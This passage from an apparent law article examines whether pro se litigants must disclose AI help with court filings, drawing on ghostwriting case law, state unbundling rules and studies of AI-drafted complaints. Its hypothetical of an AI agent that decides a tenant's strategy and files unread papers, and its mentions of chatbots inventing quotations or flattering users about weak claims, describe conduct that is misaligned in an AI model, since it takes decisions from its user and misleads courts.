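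The ABA committee accepted the second premise and disputed the other three. It argued against the first that if a lawyer has done good work, the lawyer's part "will be evident to the tribunal." A judge who can tell that a lawyer helped write a brief does not believe that the litigant wrote it alone.

Experience only partly supports the idea that judges can spot ghostwriting. *Ellis* began with briefs that showed too much legal knowledge for the prisoners who filed them, and Bhojani cites a 2002 Tenth Circuit case in which the judges noticed an "obvious legal sophistication." But he also cites *Laremont-Lopez*, where the court had been unable to confirm that some supposedly pro se litigants had lawyers. Bhojani supports ghostwriting, but he considers the difficulty of detecting it the main flaw in the ABA's approach, because a judge or an opponent who cannot spot the help may treat the litigant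 too generously. Even a judge who suspects that a lawyer was involved may not know which lawyer, or how much of the case the lawyer is running.

On the third premise, the ABA argued that the help is immaterial, because a good brief needs no lenient reading and a bad one hasn't helped the litigant. Even if this answers the leniency argument, leniency isn't the only thing at stake. In *Liu*, the judges pointed out that a hidden author can make it harder to tell whether a judge or lawyer should be disqualified, and that the ethics opinions had overlooked this. For instance, a judge might have to step aside if her former law partner had secretly written the brief. In *Johnson*, the women suing Cheek had an interest in knowing that a lawyer for his fellow defendants was writing his defense, whether or not the judge read it leniently.

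The ABA committee answered the fourth premise by saying that a ghostwriting lawyer makes "no statement at all" to the court. The lawyer may even have to keep quiet, because the duty of confidentiality can cover the fact that a client sought help. In the committee's view, the lawyer is dishonest only if the client tells the court that no lawyer helped and that statement can be attributed to the lawyer.

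Courts and commentators sometimes credit that line to *Liu*, but the Second Circuit only reported it. The judges applied a test under which silence can be deceptive. Liu would have been at fault if she knew, or should have known, either that she had a duty to disclose or that her silence could materially mislead the court. The official commentary on the duty of candor in the ABA's Model Rules also treats a failure to disclose as sometimes equivalent to a false statement. This position is more convincing, because a person who knows that a judge is relying on a mistake and keeps quiet to profit from it is being dishonest, even if everything she has filed is true. Under *Liu*, someone who could not have known of the mistake is not to blame for it.

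### Putting an AI in the lawyer's place

In the drafting version of Lena's eviction case, she might file the answer the chatbot drafted without mentioning the chatbot. Whether she has then deceived the judge depends first on what the judge believes about her.

The judge may believe that the litigant has no lawyer. This is true, and it is the belief that the rulings against ghostwriting mainly protect. In *Duran* the judges wrote that courts treat pro se litigants generously "precisely because they do not have lawyers." Judge Kane complained of a litigant who falsely appears to lack "professional assistance." Chief Judge Aldrich went further and said that he was "entirely agreeable" to skilled help from a person without a license. A chatbot can supply some legal knowledge but has no license, so it is closer to the jailhouse lawyer he accepted than to the lawyers he feared.

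The judge might also believe, falsely, that Lena wrote every word herself. That is no longer a reasonable assumption, given how much AI writing turned up in the studies of pro se filings that Kalish cites. Detection software can be wrong in both directions, but it left most filings unflagged, so a judge who assumed that every pro se litigant uses a chatbot would also be wrong much of the time. A judge with no other information should think that Lena may have used one, so her silence leaves him uncertain but does not mislead him.

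When Judge Kane wrote in 1994, a litigant who filed a competent brief had either learned some law or found a person who knew it. Judges could fairly assume that pro se litigants usually worked without help. That expectation has begun to change. In *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, the judges suspected AI use because a pro se brief was polished. Some judges surely still take a pro se signature as a sign that the person wrote the paper. But as AI drafting becomes more common, judges have less reason to assume this, and it becomes harder to blame the litigant when a judge assumes it wrongly.

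The third premise is also weaker for an AI than for a lawyer. Disclosing a chatbot's role would not reveal that a judge used to be the drafter's law partner. The judges in *Jones* could rule without deciding whether Jones had used a chatbot. Disclosure could still help by prompting a clerk to check the citations more carefully, but so many filings now involve AI that the clerk already has reason to check the citations in every filing.

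As for the fourth premise, Lena has only signed and filed her own answer. It would be different if she had told the chatbot to add spelling mistakes so that the judge would take her for an unaided amateur, written "I prepared this without any help," or asked for more patience because she had "nobody and nothing" to turn to. In each case she would be creating the false belief herself and hoping to gain from it. Otherwise, the deception argument fails against a person who uses an AI to draft what she has decided to say.

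However, the spread of AI makes it easier to hide a human ghostwriter. The ABA committee relied on judges to recognize good legal work when they saw it. A judge who receives a polished pro se brief today may recognize the quality but credit ChatGPT for a lawyer's work. So the committee's reply to the first premise is weaker than it was in 2007 for the lawyers it was meant to protect.

### When the signer did not make the decision

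A relay leaves the judge with a different false belief. In the version of Lena's case where an AI agent turns down the landlord's offer and files a counterclaim, the judge may know that software could have written the papers, but he probably still thinks that Lena chose to bring the counterclaim. Even widespread AI drafting gives him little reason to doubt this, because people who use chatbots usually still make the decision themselves.

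Here the first two premises hold, and Lena has done more than keep silent. She approved the filing without reading it, yet in federal court it would certify under Rule 11 that she had made a reasonable inquiry. (Eviction cases usually belong in state courts, many of which have a similar rule.) A false certification is an affirmative false statement, which even the ABA's position does not allow. The court can act on it even if she has no duty to disclose the AI, but it first has to find out that she did not read the filing.

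The case is harder if Lena reads the counterclaim and believes it, but files it only because the agent told her to. Her certification may then be true, since she has looked into the facts and knows the heating was off for seven weeks. The judge is mistaken only in thinking that the strategy is hers.

This mistake could affect several decisions. A judge who thinks a tenant is fighting out of conviction may spend time explaining her options, or suggest a settlement conference hoping she will reconsider. If the agent asked for a later hearing date only to wear the landlord down, a judge looking for an improper purpose will examine Lena's motives and find nothing improper. Judge Kane faced something similar in *Johnson*. Apart from the ghostwriting, he found that someone outside the courtroom had instructed one of Cheek's lawyers to defend only part of the case. He refused to let "whatever phantom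 is calling this tune" dictate the defense in his court.

One good objection to calling this deception is that judges have never had much assurance that pro se litigants make their own decisions. A tenant may do whatever her sister tells her, and a prisoner may leave his whole case to another inmate. Aldrich accepted the jailhouse lawyer without asking which of the two prisoners chose the arguments. If following another person's orders without disclosing it was not fraud in 1971, it is hard to see why following an AI's orders should be fraud now. The best answer is that the judge can question the sister or the inmate if necessary, but not the AI. That is a strong reason to want to know about the AI, but it concerns responsibility more than truthfulness.

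The deception argument is therefore strong against a relay who signs a filing without reading it, and uncertain against one who reads it and believes it. The usual remedy would not correct the judge's misunderstanding in either case. If Lena added a note saying "prepared with the help of AI," the judge would assume that the AI had only helped with drafting and would still think the decisions were hers. The Tenth Circuit saw the same problem with lawyers, and in a footnote to *Duran* it endorsed the view that disclosing the drafting is not enough if a lawyer keeps helping a supposedly pro se litigant throughout a case.

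### Whether a litigant can breach a duty by saying nothing

Even if all four premises hold, someone must also have had a duty to correct the mistake. Courts in the ghostwriting cases have based that duty mostly on the rules for lawyers, especially the duty of candor and the ban on dishonest conduct, neither of which applies to Lena or her chatbot.

*Duran* is the strongest authority for a duty on litigants, because the judges said that both Duran and Snow had misrepresented things. But they did not identify a rule that Duran had broken. The article they quoted at length relies on the lawyers' rules, and they warned only Snow. In Goldschmidt's count, courts sanctioned or threatened to sanction the ghostwriter in 32 percent of the opinions and the person who received the help in 7 percent.

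Rule 11 does not address authorship. Courts have inherent power to punish misconduct in their proceedings, and Judge Kane noted in *Johnson* that this power extends to parties as well as lawyers. But he declined to use it against experienced lawyers because they had received no clear warning. In *Liu*, the judges excused a lawyer whose profession had given her conflicting guidance. It would be odd to hold a tenant to a stricter standard when she may never have heard of ghostwriting and has no reason to think that a chatbot counts as a ghostwriter. Unless a rule, an order or a question calls for disclosure, a pro se litigant who has read and believes what she files does not breach any recognized duty by not disclosing the AI's role.

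A question from the judge changes her position, as it changed Wesley's. Once the Kansas court ordered Wesley to disclose whether she had received legal help, she could not stay silent without disobeying the order or answer falsely without lying to the court. Solomon Jones was in the same position when he responded to the court's order by denying that he had used AI. If his denial was false, it was worse than using the AI, and it would have been just as wrong if every quotation in his brief had been accurate.

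The wording of the question also matters. Lena could honestly deny having "legal assistance," since she might reasonably think the term means help from a lawyer. But she would have to say yes if asked whether she used AI, in all four versions of her case, even the one where a chatbot only corrected her grammar. A judge who wants to know whether she is a relay would learn more by asking who decided to file the counterclaim, and why.

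## What the rules on unbundled representation require

A judge who suspects that a litigant has a hidden helper can ask the litigant, but a state can also adopt a general rule on disclosing such help. Many states have done so for help from human lawyers. These rules are part of a wider reform that allowed unbundled representation, in which a lawyer handles only agreed parts of a case, such as drafting one document.

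### Why states let lawyers take on part of a case

Legal aid offices have never had enough lawyers for everyone who asks. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) describes how these offices spent decades offering limited help, such as telephone hotlines, classes on court procedure and ghostwriting. In Massachusetts, "lawyer for the day" programs for eviction cases began in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Their lawyers at first only advised tenants. They began representing tenants in mediation and arguing motions several years before the state's highest court authorized unbundled help in court. By 2012 nearly every state was changing its rules to encourage unbundled help, to serve more people and to cope with the number of pro se litigants.

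The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(c) allows a lawyer to take on only part of a case if the limit is "reasonable under the circumstances" and the client gives informed consent. Some states require more than spoken consent. Florida generally requires it in writing, and Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* require the client to sign a document that sets out the lawyer's limited role.

According to The Florida Bar (2026), for a client's consent to be informed, the lawyer ordinarily has to tell her about the arrangement's advantages and disadvantages and her alternatives. A limit on the representation can be unreasonable even if she agrees to it, for example if a consultation is too short to produce advice she can rely on. The lawyer also may not ask her to give up the right to fire him or to settle the case. Within the agreed task, he owes her the usual duties of competence, communication,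 confidentiality and avoiding conflicts of interest.

Unbundled work can include speaking in court. A lawyer who appears for a client normally needs the judge's permission to leave the case, so one who agrees to handle a single hearing risks having to handle the rest. A limited appearance reduces that risk. In Illinois, the lawyer files a form stating what the appearance covers, and the other side must then send its papers to both lawyer and client, according to Illinois Courts' *Limited Scope Representation*. According to SRLN, a network concerned with self-represented litigants, the lawyer can end the appearance by asking to withdraw at a hearing the client attends, or by giving written notice, after which the client has 21 days to object. The judge must allow the withdrawal unless the judge expressly finds that the agreed work is unfinished.

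### Whether limited help is enough

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy compared limited help with full representation in eviction disputes on the Massachusetts North Shore. Most of these disputes went to a specialist housing court if the landlord sued. Everyone in the study first attended a class or met a legal aid lawyer, and those whose landlord had already sued got help with their answer forms. The researchers then randomly assigned 85 people to an offer of full representation and 99 to a lawyer-for-the-day program. The program's lawyers negotiated for them in the courthouse hallway and in mediation, but did not file motions or speak to the judge on their behalf. Lawyers spent an average of 12.4 hours on each case in the first group and an estimated 1.7 hours in the second.

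The two groups had almost the same results. Of the people offered full representation, 33 percent kept their homes, compared with 34 percent of the others. Where rent or other substantial sums were in dispute, people offered full representation saved the equivalent of 1.8 months' rent on average, and the others saved 1.6. Greiner and colleagues warn that a trial this small could detect only large differences.

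The trial does not show that limited help is better than none, because no group went without help. It also compared offers of help, which not everyone took up. Among people in the second group whose cases reached court, only about 56 percent used the lawyer for the day. The court was also unusual. Its staff pressed both sides to settle before they saw the judge, and only seven of the 137 cases that reached litigation had an evidentiary hearing. In the same team's companion trial in a Massachusetts District Court, about two thirds of the people offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. Together, the trials suggest that the value of a full-service lawyer depends heavily on the court and the kind of case.

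Drafting is the part of a lawyer's work that a chatbot can most easily take over. LegalAidResearch summarizes another eviction study, a non-randomized study of tenants in one California court, which found that unbundled help with drafting a response to the lawsuit had no measurable effect on the outcome. Neither that study nor the Massachusetts trials tested whether it matters if the court knows about the help. In the housing court, the lawyers for the day stood next to their clients, so the court could see the help.

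### Four approaches to a lawyer's drafting

States differ on what the court should learn when a lawyer drafts a document but does not appear. Under California Courts' *Rule 3.37. Nondisclosure of attorney assistance in preparation of court documents* (2025), a lawyer hired only to draft in a civil case "is not required to disclose within the text of the documents" that he was involved. The *California Rules of Court 2026* contain the same rule for family cases. The only exception is that a litigant who asks the court to award her the drafting costs must disclose the lawyer's name, the tasks and the basis of the bill, because the judge cannot set a fair amount without them.

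Illinois Supreme Court Rule 137 also lets a lawyer draft a client's court paper without signing it or disclosing his involvement, and the rule's certification requirements do not apply to him. He may rely on the client's account of the facts unless he knows it is false. The client signs the paper, and the law firm RDK Legal (2024) warns, based on a 2023 Illinois appeal, that a pro se litigant can still be sanctioned even if a lawyer reviewed her papers.

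Washington State lets lawyers ghostwrite, but the Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* on the subject requires them to comply with the state's Rule 11 and the duty of candor. A ghostwriter who has reason to doubt the client's facts must investigate them himself. A court can therefore let a lawyer remain anonymous without excusing him from checking the filing.

Florida requires only the statement that came up in *Hood*, "Prepared with the assistance of counsel," and not the lawyer's signature. The Florida Bar explains in its comment on the rule that, without the statement, the court might think the litigant had received no help from a lawyer. The judge learns that a lawyer helped, but not which lawyer or how much.

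Another approach requires disclosure only if the help was substantial. Hunt, writing for the Pro Bono Institute, reports that a few jurisdictions take this approach, though its best-known wordings come from ethics opinions and judgments. The American Bar Association's 2007 opinion on ghostwriting cites a 1988 Virginia opinion under which a lawyer who hides "active or substantial assistance," including drafting pleadings, may be misrepresenting the facts. The Tenth Circuit's *Duran* ruling applies a similar test to appeal briefs.

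A rule that requires disclosure only of substantial help should spare a lawyer who corrects a date or explains a form. But the New York State Bar once decided that preparing even a simple pleading was "active and substantial" help, according to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering*. On that reading, almost any drafting counts. A later opinion from the New York County lawyers' association (NYCLA) requires disclosure only "where necessary," for instance because a court rule or a judge's order requires it, or because silence would amount to a misrepresentation.

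Rhode Island requires the most disclosure. The Rhode Island Supreme Court's *R.I. Sup. Ct. R. 1.2*, in line with the state's *Pichette* decision, requires the lawyer to sign the paper and disclose "his or her identity and the nature and extent of the assistance." The rule also requires a note that the signature is not an appearance in the case, which was optional under *Pichette*. The lawyer's work for the client ends when everything he agreed to draft has been filed. The court in *Pichette* had found no violation of its Rule 11, according to Justia's summary of *FIA Card Servs., N.A. v. Pichette* (2015), and based the duty to disclose on the rules of professional conduct instead. Colorado also required lawyers to put their name, address, telephone number and registration number on such papers, according to a 2006 bar note that the ABA opinion cites.

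Even a detailed rule leaves doubt about what counts as drafting. The Rhode Island Supreme Court Ethics Advisory Panel (2026) considered for the first time whether a lawyer's informal help to a friend counted as drafting.

### A certificate from the litigant

All of these rules address the lawyer, so they depend on people who can lose a license. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, which condemned ghostwriting in *Laremont-Lopez*, puts the duty on the litigant instead. She can declare under penalty of perjury, on the court's *Local Rule 83.1(N) Certification* (2024), that no attorney helped her with the document. If attorneys did help, she must name them, as an older version of the form shows. The 2024 revision of the court's *Pro Se Litigant Reference Handbook* (2017) calls for a certificate with every document she submits.

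Florida's family rule, reproduced in Divorce.law's *Fla. Fam. L.R.P. 12.040* (2025), similarly requires a pro se party who had a lawyer's help with a paper to certify that she had that help. The Virginia form is stricter because it also requires an answer from people who had no help. If a litigant in a Florida family case files no certificate, the judge cannot tell whether she had no lawyer or overlooked the rule. In Virginia, a missing certificate indicates a problem, and a clerk can ask for it.

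This removes one difficulty with requiring pro se litigants to disclose help, because even a tenant who has never heard of ghostwriting can read a one-sentence declaration and decide whether it is true. The penalty for a false answer also falls on the person who gave it, even if the court never finds the lawyer.

### How the other side's lawyer may deal with her

Disclosure also affects how the opposing lawyer may treat a litigant. Model Rule 4.2 forbids a lawyer to discuss a case with someone he knows has a lawyer for it, unless that lawyer consents or the law allows the contact. The rule protects clients from being talked into a bad settlement or a damaging admission when their lawyer is absent. Under Model Rule 4.3, the opposing lawyer may talk to a litigant who has no lawyer, but he may not pretend to be neutral, and he must correct her if she misunderstands his role. If her interests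 may conflict with his client's, the only legal advice he may give her is to get a lawyer.

Someone with an unbundled lawyer falls partly under the rule for represented people and partly under the rule for unrepresented people. Under ABA Formal Opinion 472 (2015), the subject being discussed determines which rule applies. If her lawyer is handling settlement talks, the opposing lawyer must discuss settlement with him but may speak to her directly about matters outside his role. The opinion also recommends that a lawyer who has reason to think someone is getting limited legal help begin by asking whether she has a lawyer.

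Missouri treats a partly represented person as unrepresented unless her lawyer sends the other side written notice. In Washington State, people whose ghostwriting lawyers stay anonymous also count as unrepresented under the no-contact rule, according to *Anonymous Assistance* (Washington State Bar News, 2022). A client who keeps her lawyer secret therefore loses some protection from direct contact by the other side's lawyer, so she has her own reason to disclose him.

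Lena, the tenant whose landlord is trying to evict her, would gain nothing comparable by disclosing that a chatbot advises her. She still has no lawyer, so her landlord's lawyer may call her directly. Rule 4.3 may require him to explain that he represents the landlord and cannot advise her, but if her AI agent is answering her e-mail, the explanation may reach only the agent.

### Lena's AI under rules written for lawyers

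As written, none of the four approaches requires Lena to mention her AI, because the rules refer only to attorneys, lawyers or counsel. If she added Florida's sentence to her answer to be safe, the sentence would be false. In the federal court in Virginia, she could truthfully certify that no attorney had helped her, even if an AI agent ran her case. A litigant there who paid a lawyer for an hour's drafting would have to name the lawyer.

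If a state replaced "lawyer" with "AI" in its rule, much of what makes the rule work would be missing. California can let a lawyer ghostwrite without disclosure partly because he still owes his client competent work and can lose his license. If the client discovers a serious mistake, she can complain to the bar or sue him for malpractice. A chatbot has no license and no lawyer-client relationship with Lena, so the same rule would let her use an undisclosed helper that has none of a lawyer's duties to her. A regulated provider such as England's Garfield AI is different, because regulators can hold the law firm behind the software to professional rules.

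Informed consent is also hard for a chatbot to reproduce. Under Model Rule 1.2(c), a lawyer who limits the representation must get the client's informed consent and judge whether the limit is reasonable for that client and case. A chatbot can display a general warning about what it will not do, and Lena can click to accept it, but neither step involves that judgment.

An unbundled lawyer does part of the work and leaves the rest to the client. When the agent runs Lena's case, the arrangement isn't unbundled, because she has handed over all of the work, including the decision on the landlord's offer, which the rules for lawyers reserve for the client.

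An AI agent also cannot enter a limited appearance, so the judge has no lawyer to call and the landlord has none to send papers to. If Lena's subscription lapses a week before the hearing, the agent may stop working, and she will not get the 21 days to object. The court may not find out until she arrives unprepared.

The disclosures are easier to adapt, provided the duty falls on Lena, as it does in the Virginia court. The table shows what she would have to say if a state rewrote each rule for AI. It assumes the AI also wrote her answer in the last three versions of her case.

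| Rule rewritten for AI | Polishing | Drafting | Advising | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bare statement | An AI helped | An AI helped | An AI helped | An AI helped |
| Substantial help only | Nothing | An AI helped substantially | An AI helped substantially | An AI helped substantially |
| Named helper, with nature and extent of help | Which AI, and that it corrected her grammar | Which AI, and that it wrote the answer to her instructions | Which AI, and that it recommended fighting and wrote the answer | Which AI, and that it chose the strategy and wrote the answer |

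A bare statement that a filer had help is easy to make and almost anyone can understand it, but a judge learns less from it when the helper is an AI than when it is a lawyer. "Counsel" at least means a licensed person with known duties, while "AI" could mean a grammar checker or an agent that rejected a settlement. Requiring disclosure only of substantial help would exclude the grammar checker and spare the court many trivial statements, but it would still not show whether a tenant made her own decisions or left them all to the AI.

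Only Rhode Island's "nature and extent" wording could do that, and only if Lena read it broadly. The rule was written for help with documents, so she might reasonably report that an AI wrote the answer without mentioning that it also chose the counterclaim. If the agent told her what to file and she wrote the paper herself, a rule about drafting might not require her to report anything.

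## Whether hidden help earns unfair leniency

Lena's landlord may not care whether she deceived the judge. If he learned that a chatbot had written her answer, he could make a simpler complaint: the judge read her papers generously because she had no lawyer, although her help wrote about as well as one. Judge Kane accepted the same complaint about a hidden lawyer in *Johnson*. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

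1. Courts read a pro se litigant's papers more generously than a lawyer's.
2. If she files a strong paper and hides the help behind it, the court takes the paper for her own unaided work.
3. She therefore gets both skilled drafting and a generous reading, while her opponent gets only the drafting.

The ABA replied that judges can see skilled drafting on the page and that only weak papers need a generous reading, and both replies apply here too. Defenders of ghostwriting can add that a judge who learns of the help can stop being generous.

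The point about weak papers is the best of these replies. Suppose Lena writes, with no help, that the apartment was freezing and she shouldn't have to pay. A generous judge will treat this as the defense that the home was unfit to live in, even though she never names it. If a lawyer drafts her answer, it will already name the defense, so a generous reading adds nothing. But if the lawyer makes a mistake, such as leaving out an argument, a generous reading might correct it, and the landlord would then have a real grievance.

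### When courts stop being generous

In *Spira v. J.P. Morgan Chase & Co* (2d Cir. 2012), Robert Spira sued the bank for freezing an account that he said held only Social Security money. His wife, a licensed attorney, represented him in the trial court, but he appealed pro se. Chase asserted that she had ghostwritten his appeal briefs, and he did not dispute it. In a footnote, the Second Circuit denied him the "special consideration" that pro se parties usually get. It then treated one of his claims as abandoned because his brief gave it a single conclusory sentence. A more lenient reading might have excused that, though the court did not say so. The court imposed no sanction.

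The Second Circuit's *Craig v. the City of New York* (2025) concerned help that nobody had hidden. Albert Craig's lawyer sued the city and several jail officials, amended the complaint once, asked to amend it again, and then withdrew. Craig filed the next version himself, taking much of it from the lawyer's draft. The trial judge declined to read it generously, and the appeals court upheld that decision. Both rulings are summary orders, which later courts may cite but need not follow.

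In both cases the court knew about the lawyer. Spira's wife had appeared for him earlier, and the draft that Craig borrowed from was already in the court's file. A judge cannot withdraw leniency because of help she doesn't know about, so when the lawyer is hidden, this reply works only if someone discloses the help or the other side finds out.

Without disclosure, a judge has to infer hidden help from clues. In *Andre v. Warden*, a District of Connecticut judge issued an order in July 2025 because he suspected an attorney was secretly helping a man who had filed a petition against a prison warden. The papers were "unusually well-written and formatted for a pro se litigant," carried electronic images of a signature, and did not resemble the man's handwritten filings in other courts. The signatures and handwriting are still useful clues, but a chatbot can now supply the good writing and formatting.

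### How much AI text reaches the courts

Two studies from 2026 measure how common AI drafting has become in US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The pro se share stayed near 11 percent for almost two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in fields where people already often sued without lawyers, such as civil rights and foreclosure.

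To look for AI-generated text in complaints, Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. They ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector, and counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated the text. Only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 was a hit. The share rose to 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The 2026 figure is based on 36 hits among 200 complaints, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent.

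The 18 percent comes from a sample that includes complaints by lawyers as well as pro se litigants, although people often describe it as a rate for pro se filings. The sample probably contains too many complaints by lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents in the archive it comes from. Kalish's figure for pro se filings seems to rest on the same sample. If pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do, which seems likely, their true rate is higher than 18 percent.

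Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation did not include legal text, and that detectors wrongly flag second-language writers more often than native speakers. Pangram made at most one mistake on the 800 older complaints, which largely resolves the objection about legal text. Those complaints are weaker evidence about second-language writers, because lawyers wrote many of them. Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has paraphrased or mixed with their own writing.

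Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, analyzed about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise in the share of pro se plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 percent. He then examined 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases. He used three traits that earlier research had linked to AI writing, rather than a commercial detector: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He ranked every complaint on each trait and flagged those whose ranks averaged above the 75th percentile.

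Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that crossed the same threshold. The remaining increase was 13.9 percent of free-form complaints and 4.3 percent of those on court forms, which have less room for AI prose. The flagged share also rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but so did many other things. The growing overlap among the three traits is more convincing. All three were strong in 2.1 percent of free-form complaints before ChatGPT and 8.3 percent after it.

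The subtraction corrects the total but not the individual flags. Someone can still be flagged because they, or a lawyer secretly writing for them, naturally write uniform sentences. People who used a chatbot only for research, translation or light editing may not be flagged.

Neither study proves that AI caused the rise in lawsuits, and Georgetown Law suggests household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law as other causes. The leniency argument, though, depends more on how often an AI wrote the filing than on why the person sued. A judge can no longer infer from a fluent pro se complaint that a lawyer helped, and the studies provide no reliable way to tell whether an AI wrote a particular complaint.

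### Polished papers that fail

Cohen-Sasson also compared the flagged complaints with the others filed after ChatGPT's release. The table covers complaints that people wrote freely, and its last three rows include only cases that had ended.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
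| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins is small enough to be chance, but the difference in dismissals probably isn't. The flagged complaints looked more like legal work and did worse. Easy drafting may lead more people with weak claims to file, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may persuade her that a weak claim is strong, so the worse results don't necessarily mean that AI damaged good cases. The complaints date from before October 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have narrowed.

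Donald Sauve of Minnesota filed a handwritten lawsuit against his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge. The court dismissed it in less than a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later, according to TechSpot, he returned with a neatly typed complaint and 50 further filings, which he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. The court dismissed that case too.

Cases like his weaken the ABA's reply about weak papers. That reply depends on good form and good substance going together, as they usually do when a competent lawyer writes the brief. An AI-drafted complaint can be well organized and full of citations but still lack the facts a court needs, so a generous reading could in principle help a weak paper that looks strong.

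Hidden AI help will seldom earn unfair leniency in practice. A generous reading excuses wrong labels and clumsy wording, but a chatbot rarely makes those mistakes. It does not supply missing facts, and even a pro se plaintiff must state a plausible claim, as Shuster (2023) explains in *Special Solicitude*. In October 2025 a federal judge in Arizona received what looked like a ChatGPT complaint. It cited statutes and legal authority but alleged no facts, so a generous reading could not have saved it. The judge told the plaintiff to write any new version personally, without AI, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2025).

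*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) notes that some judges see better organization in pro se filings but no better arguments. Judge Braswell is more positive. According to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*, she can often understand a litigant's arguments more clearly when AI has helped to draft them. If so, AI help reduces the judge's need to read a filing generously and guess what the litigant meant.

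No study has directly measured whether litigants who hide their use of AI get more leniency than they should. Case outcomes offer an indirect check, because a large unfair advantage ought to show up in them. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that dismissals rose from about 60 percent to 63 percent and settlements from 20 to 23 percent, while losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Wins stayed below 1 percent. The fall in losses and the rise in settlements could reflect a modest benefit from AI or a change in the mix of cases, but neither would show that judges had been too generous.

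The opponent has a stronger complaint about the number of filings. Shah and Levy counted the entries in each case's docket, the court's running list of filings and orders, over its first 180 days. The average for pro se cases rose from 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. Defense lawyer Kraig Long faced 21 motions, at times nearly one a day, from a plaintiff who drafted with AI in a case Long had thought weak (Law360's *His Client Got A Pro Se Suit. Then The AI Filings Started*). Long would have had to answer those motions even if the judge had read them strictly. A judge who wants fewer filings has to limit them, as Judge Patrick Schiltz did when he ordered that anything more from Sauve would be "shredded without any additional notice."

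### Leniency toward mistakes

Judges can also be lenient about punishment, where a litigant who uses AI may have more to gain. *7th Circ. Cautions Pro Se Litigants To Avoid AI-Induced Errors* (Bott, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit did not sanction Jones for his invented quotations, sent his case back to the lower court, and wrote that AI holds "great promise" for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

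The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks court orders on AI, describes similar patience in New York. In November 2025 Judge Broderick found two invented quotations in a pro se plaintiff's letter. He was sympathetic, and reminded the man of his rule on disclosing and checking AI work. In another case the firm tracks, Judge Roumel declined to punish a plaintiff for citing fictional authority, partly because the defendant hadn't asked for sanctions, but warned that similar filings could lead to sanctions in the future.

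Other judges have been stricter. A magistrate judge fined a plaintiff named Brownfield over AI-invented material in his employment case. Brownfield asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing that precedent gives pro se litigants "greater leniency" because they lack a legal background. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen lawsuits against employers in which judges had recently warned or sanctioned pro se plaintiffs for similar errors.

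Brownfield's argument extends leniency beyond the reason for it. Courts read pro se papers generously because an untrained person is likely to "forfeit important rights through inadvertence," as a Second Circuit ruling quoted by Shuster puts it. Citing an invented case mainly wastes the judge's and the other side's time and doesn't forfeit any of the litigant's rights. Her lack of training still affects how much blame she deserves, at least the first time. After a warning like Judge Roumel's, she knows that chatbots invent cases and can't claim ignorance again.

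### The litigant's knowledge or the paper's quality

A judge who learns that an AI wrote a litigant's papers must decide whether to be less generous. She could base that decision on the quality of the papers or on how much the litigant understands. Most Second Circuit law focuses on the litigant. In *Tracy v. Freshwater* (2010), an experienced pro se litigant complained that the trial court had stopped making allowances for him altogether. The appeals court said that judges may hold such a litigant to the particular requirements he already knows, but that this knowledge does not justify withdrawing all leniency.

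A lawyer who represents herself ordinarily gets no leniency from the court. In *Torres v. Mount Sinai Hospital*, a plaintiff lost that leniency after appearing as an attorney in the case. In *United States v. Pierce*, the judges refused leniency to a disbarred lawyer, who no longer had a license but still had the training. On this approach, a chatbot's knowledge shouldn't count against Lena unless she has learned something from the chatbot.

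Judges have also treated the quality of a filing as evidence of the person's experience. Shuster, a law clerk who wrote a guide to the practice in northern New York, says a judge may consider, among other things, whether submissions are typed, cogent and supported by legal argument. This inference made sense when someone who filed such papers had probably learned how to write them, but now a chatbot may have written them from a two-sentence prompt.

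*Craig* seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the appeals court considered where the complaint came from rather than what Craig knew. But a lawyer had chosen what went into most of that complaint, so the trial judge could reasonably assume it contained the best available version of Craig's claims. Courts dismissed the flagged complaints too often to justify the same assumption about AI drafts yet. If AI drafts become as dependable as a competent lawyer's, the reasoning in *Craig* will apply to them too.

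Lena's case shows the problem with judging litigants by their filings alone. Her answer is equally polished whether she told the chatbot what to say or let an agent decide everything, so a judge who went by its quality would treat her as experienced either way. If the agent had decided everything, she would arrive at the hearing unable to explain her own counterclaim, before a judge who saw no need to help her. Without AI, she might have filed two handwritten pages, and the judge would have known to go slowly.

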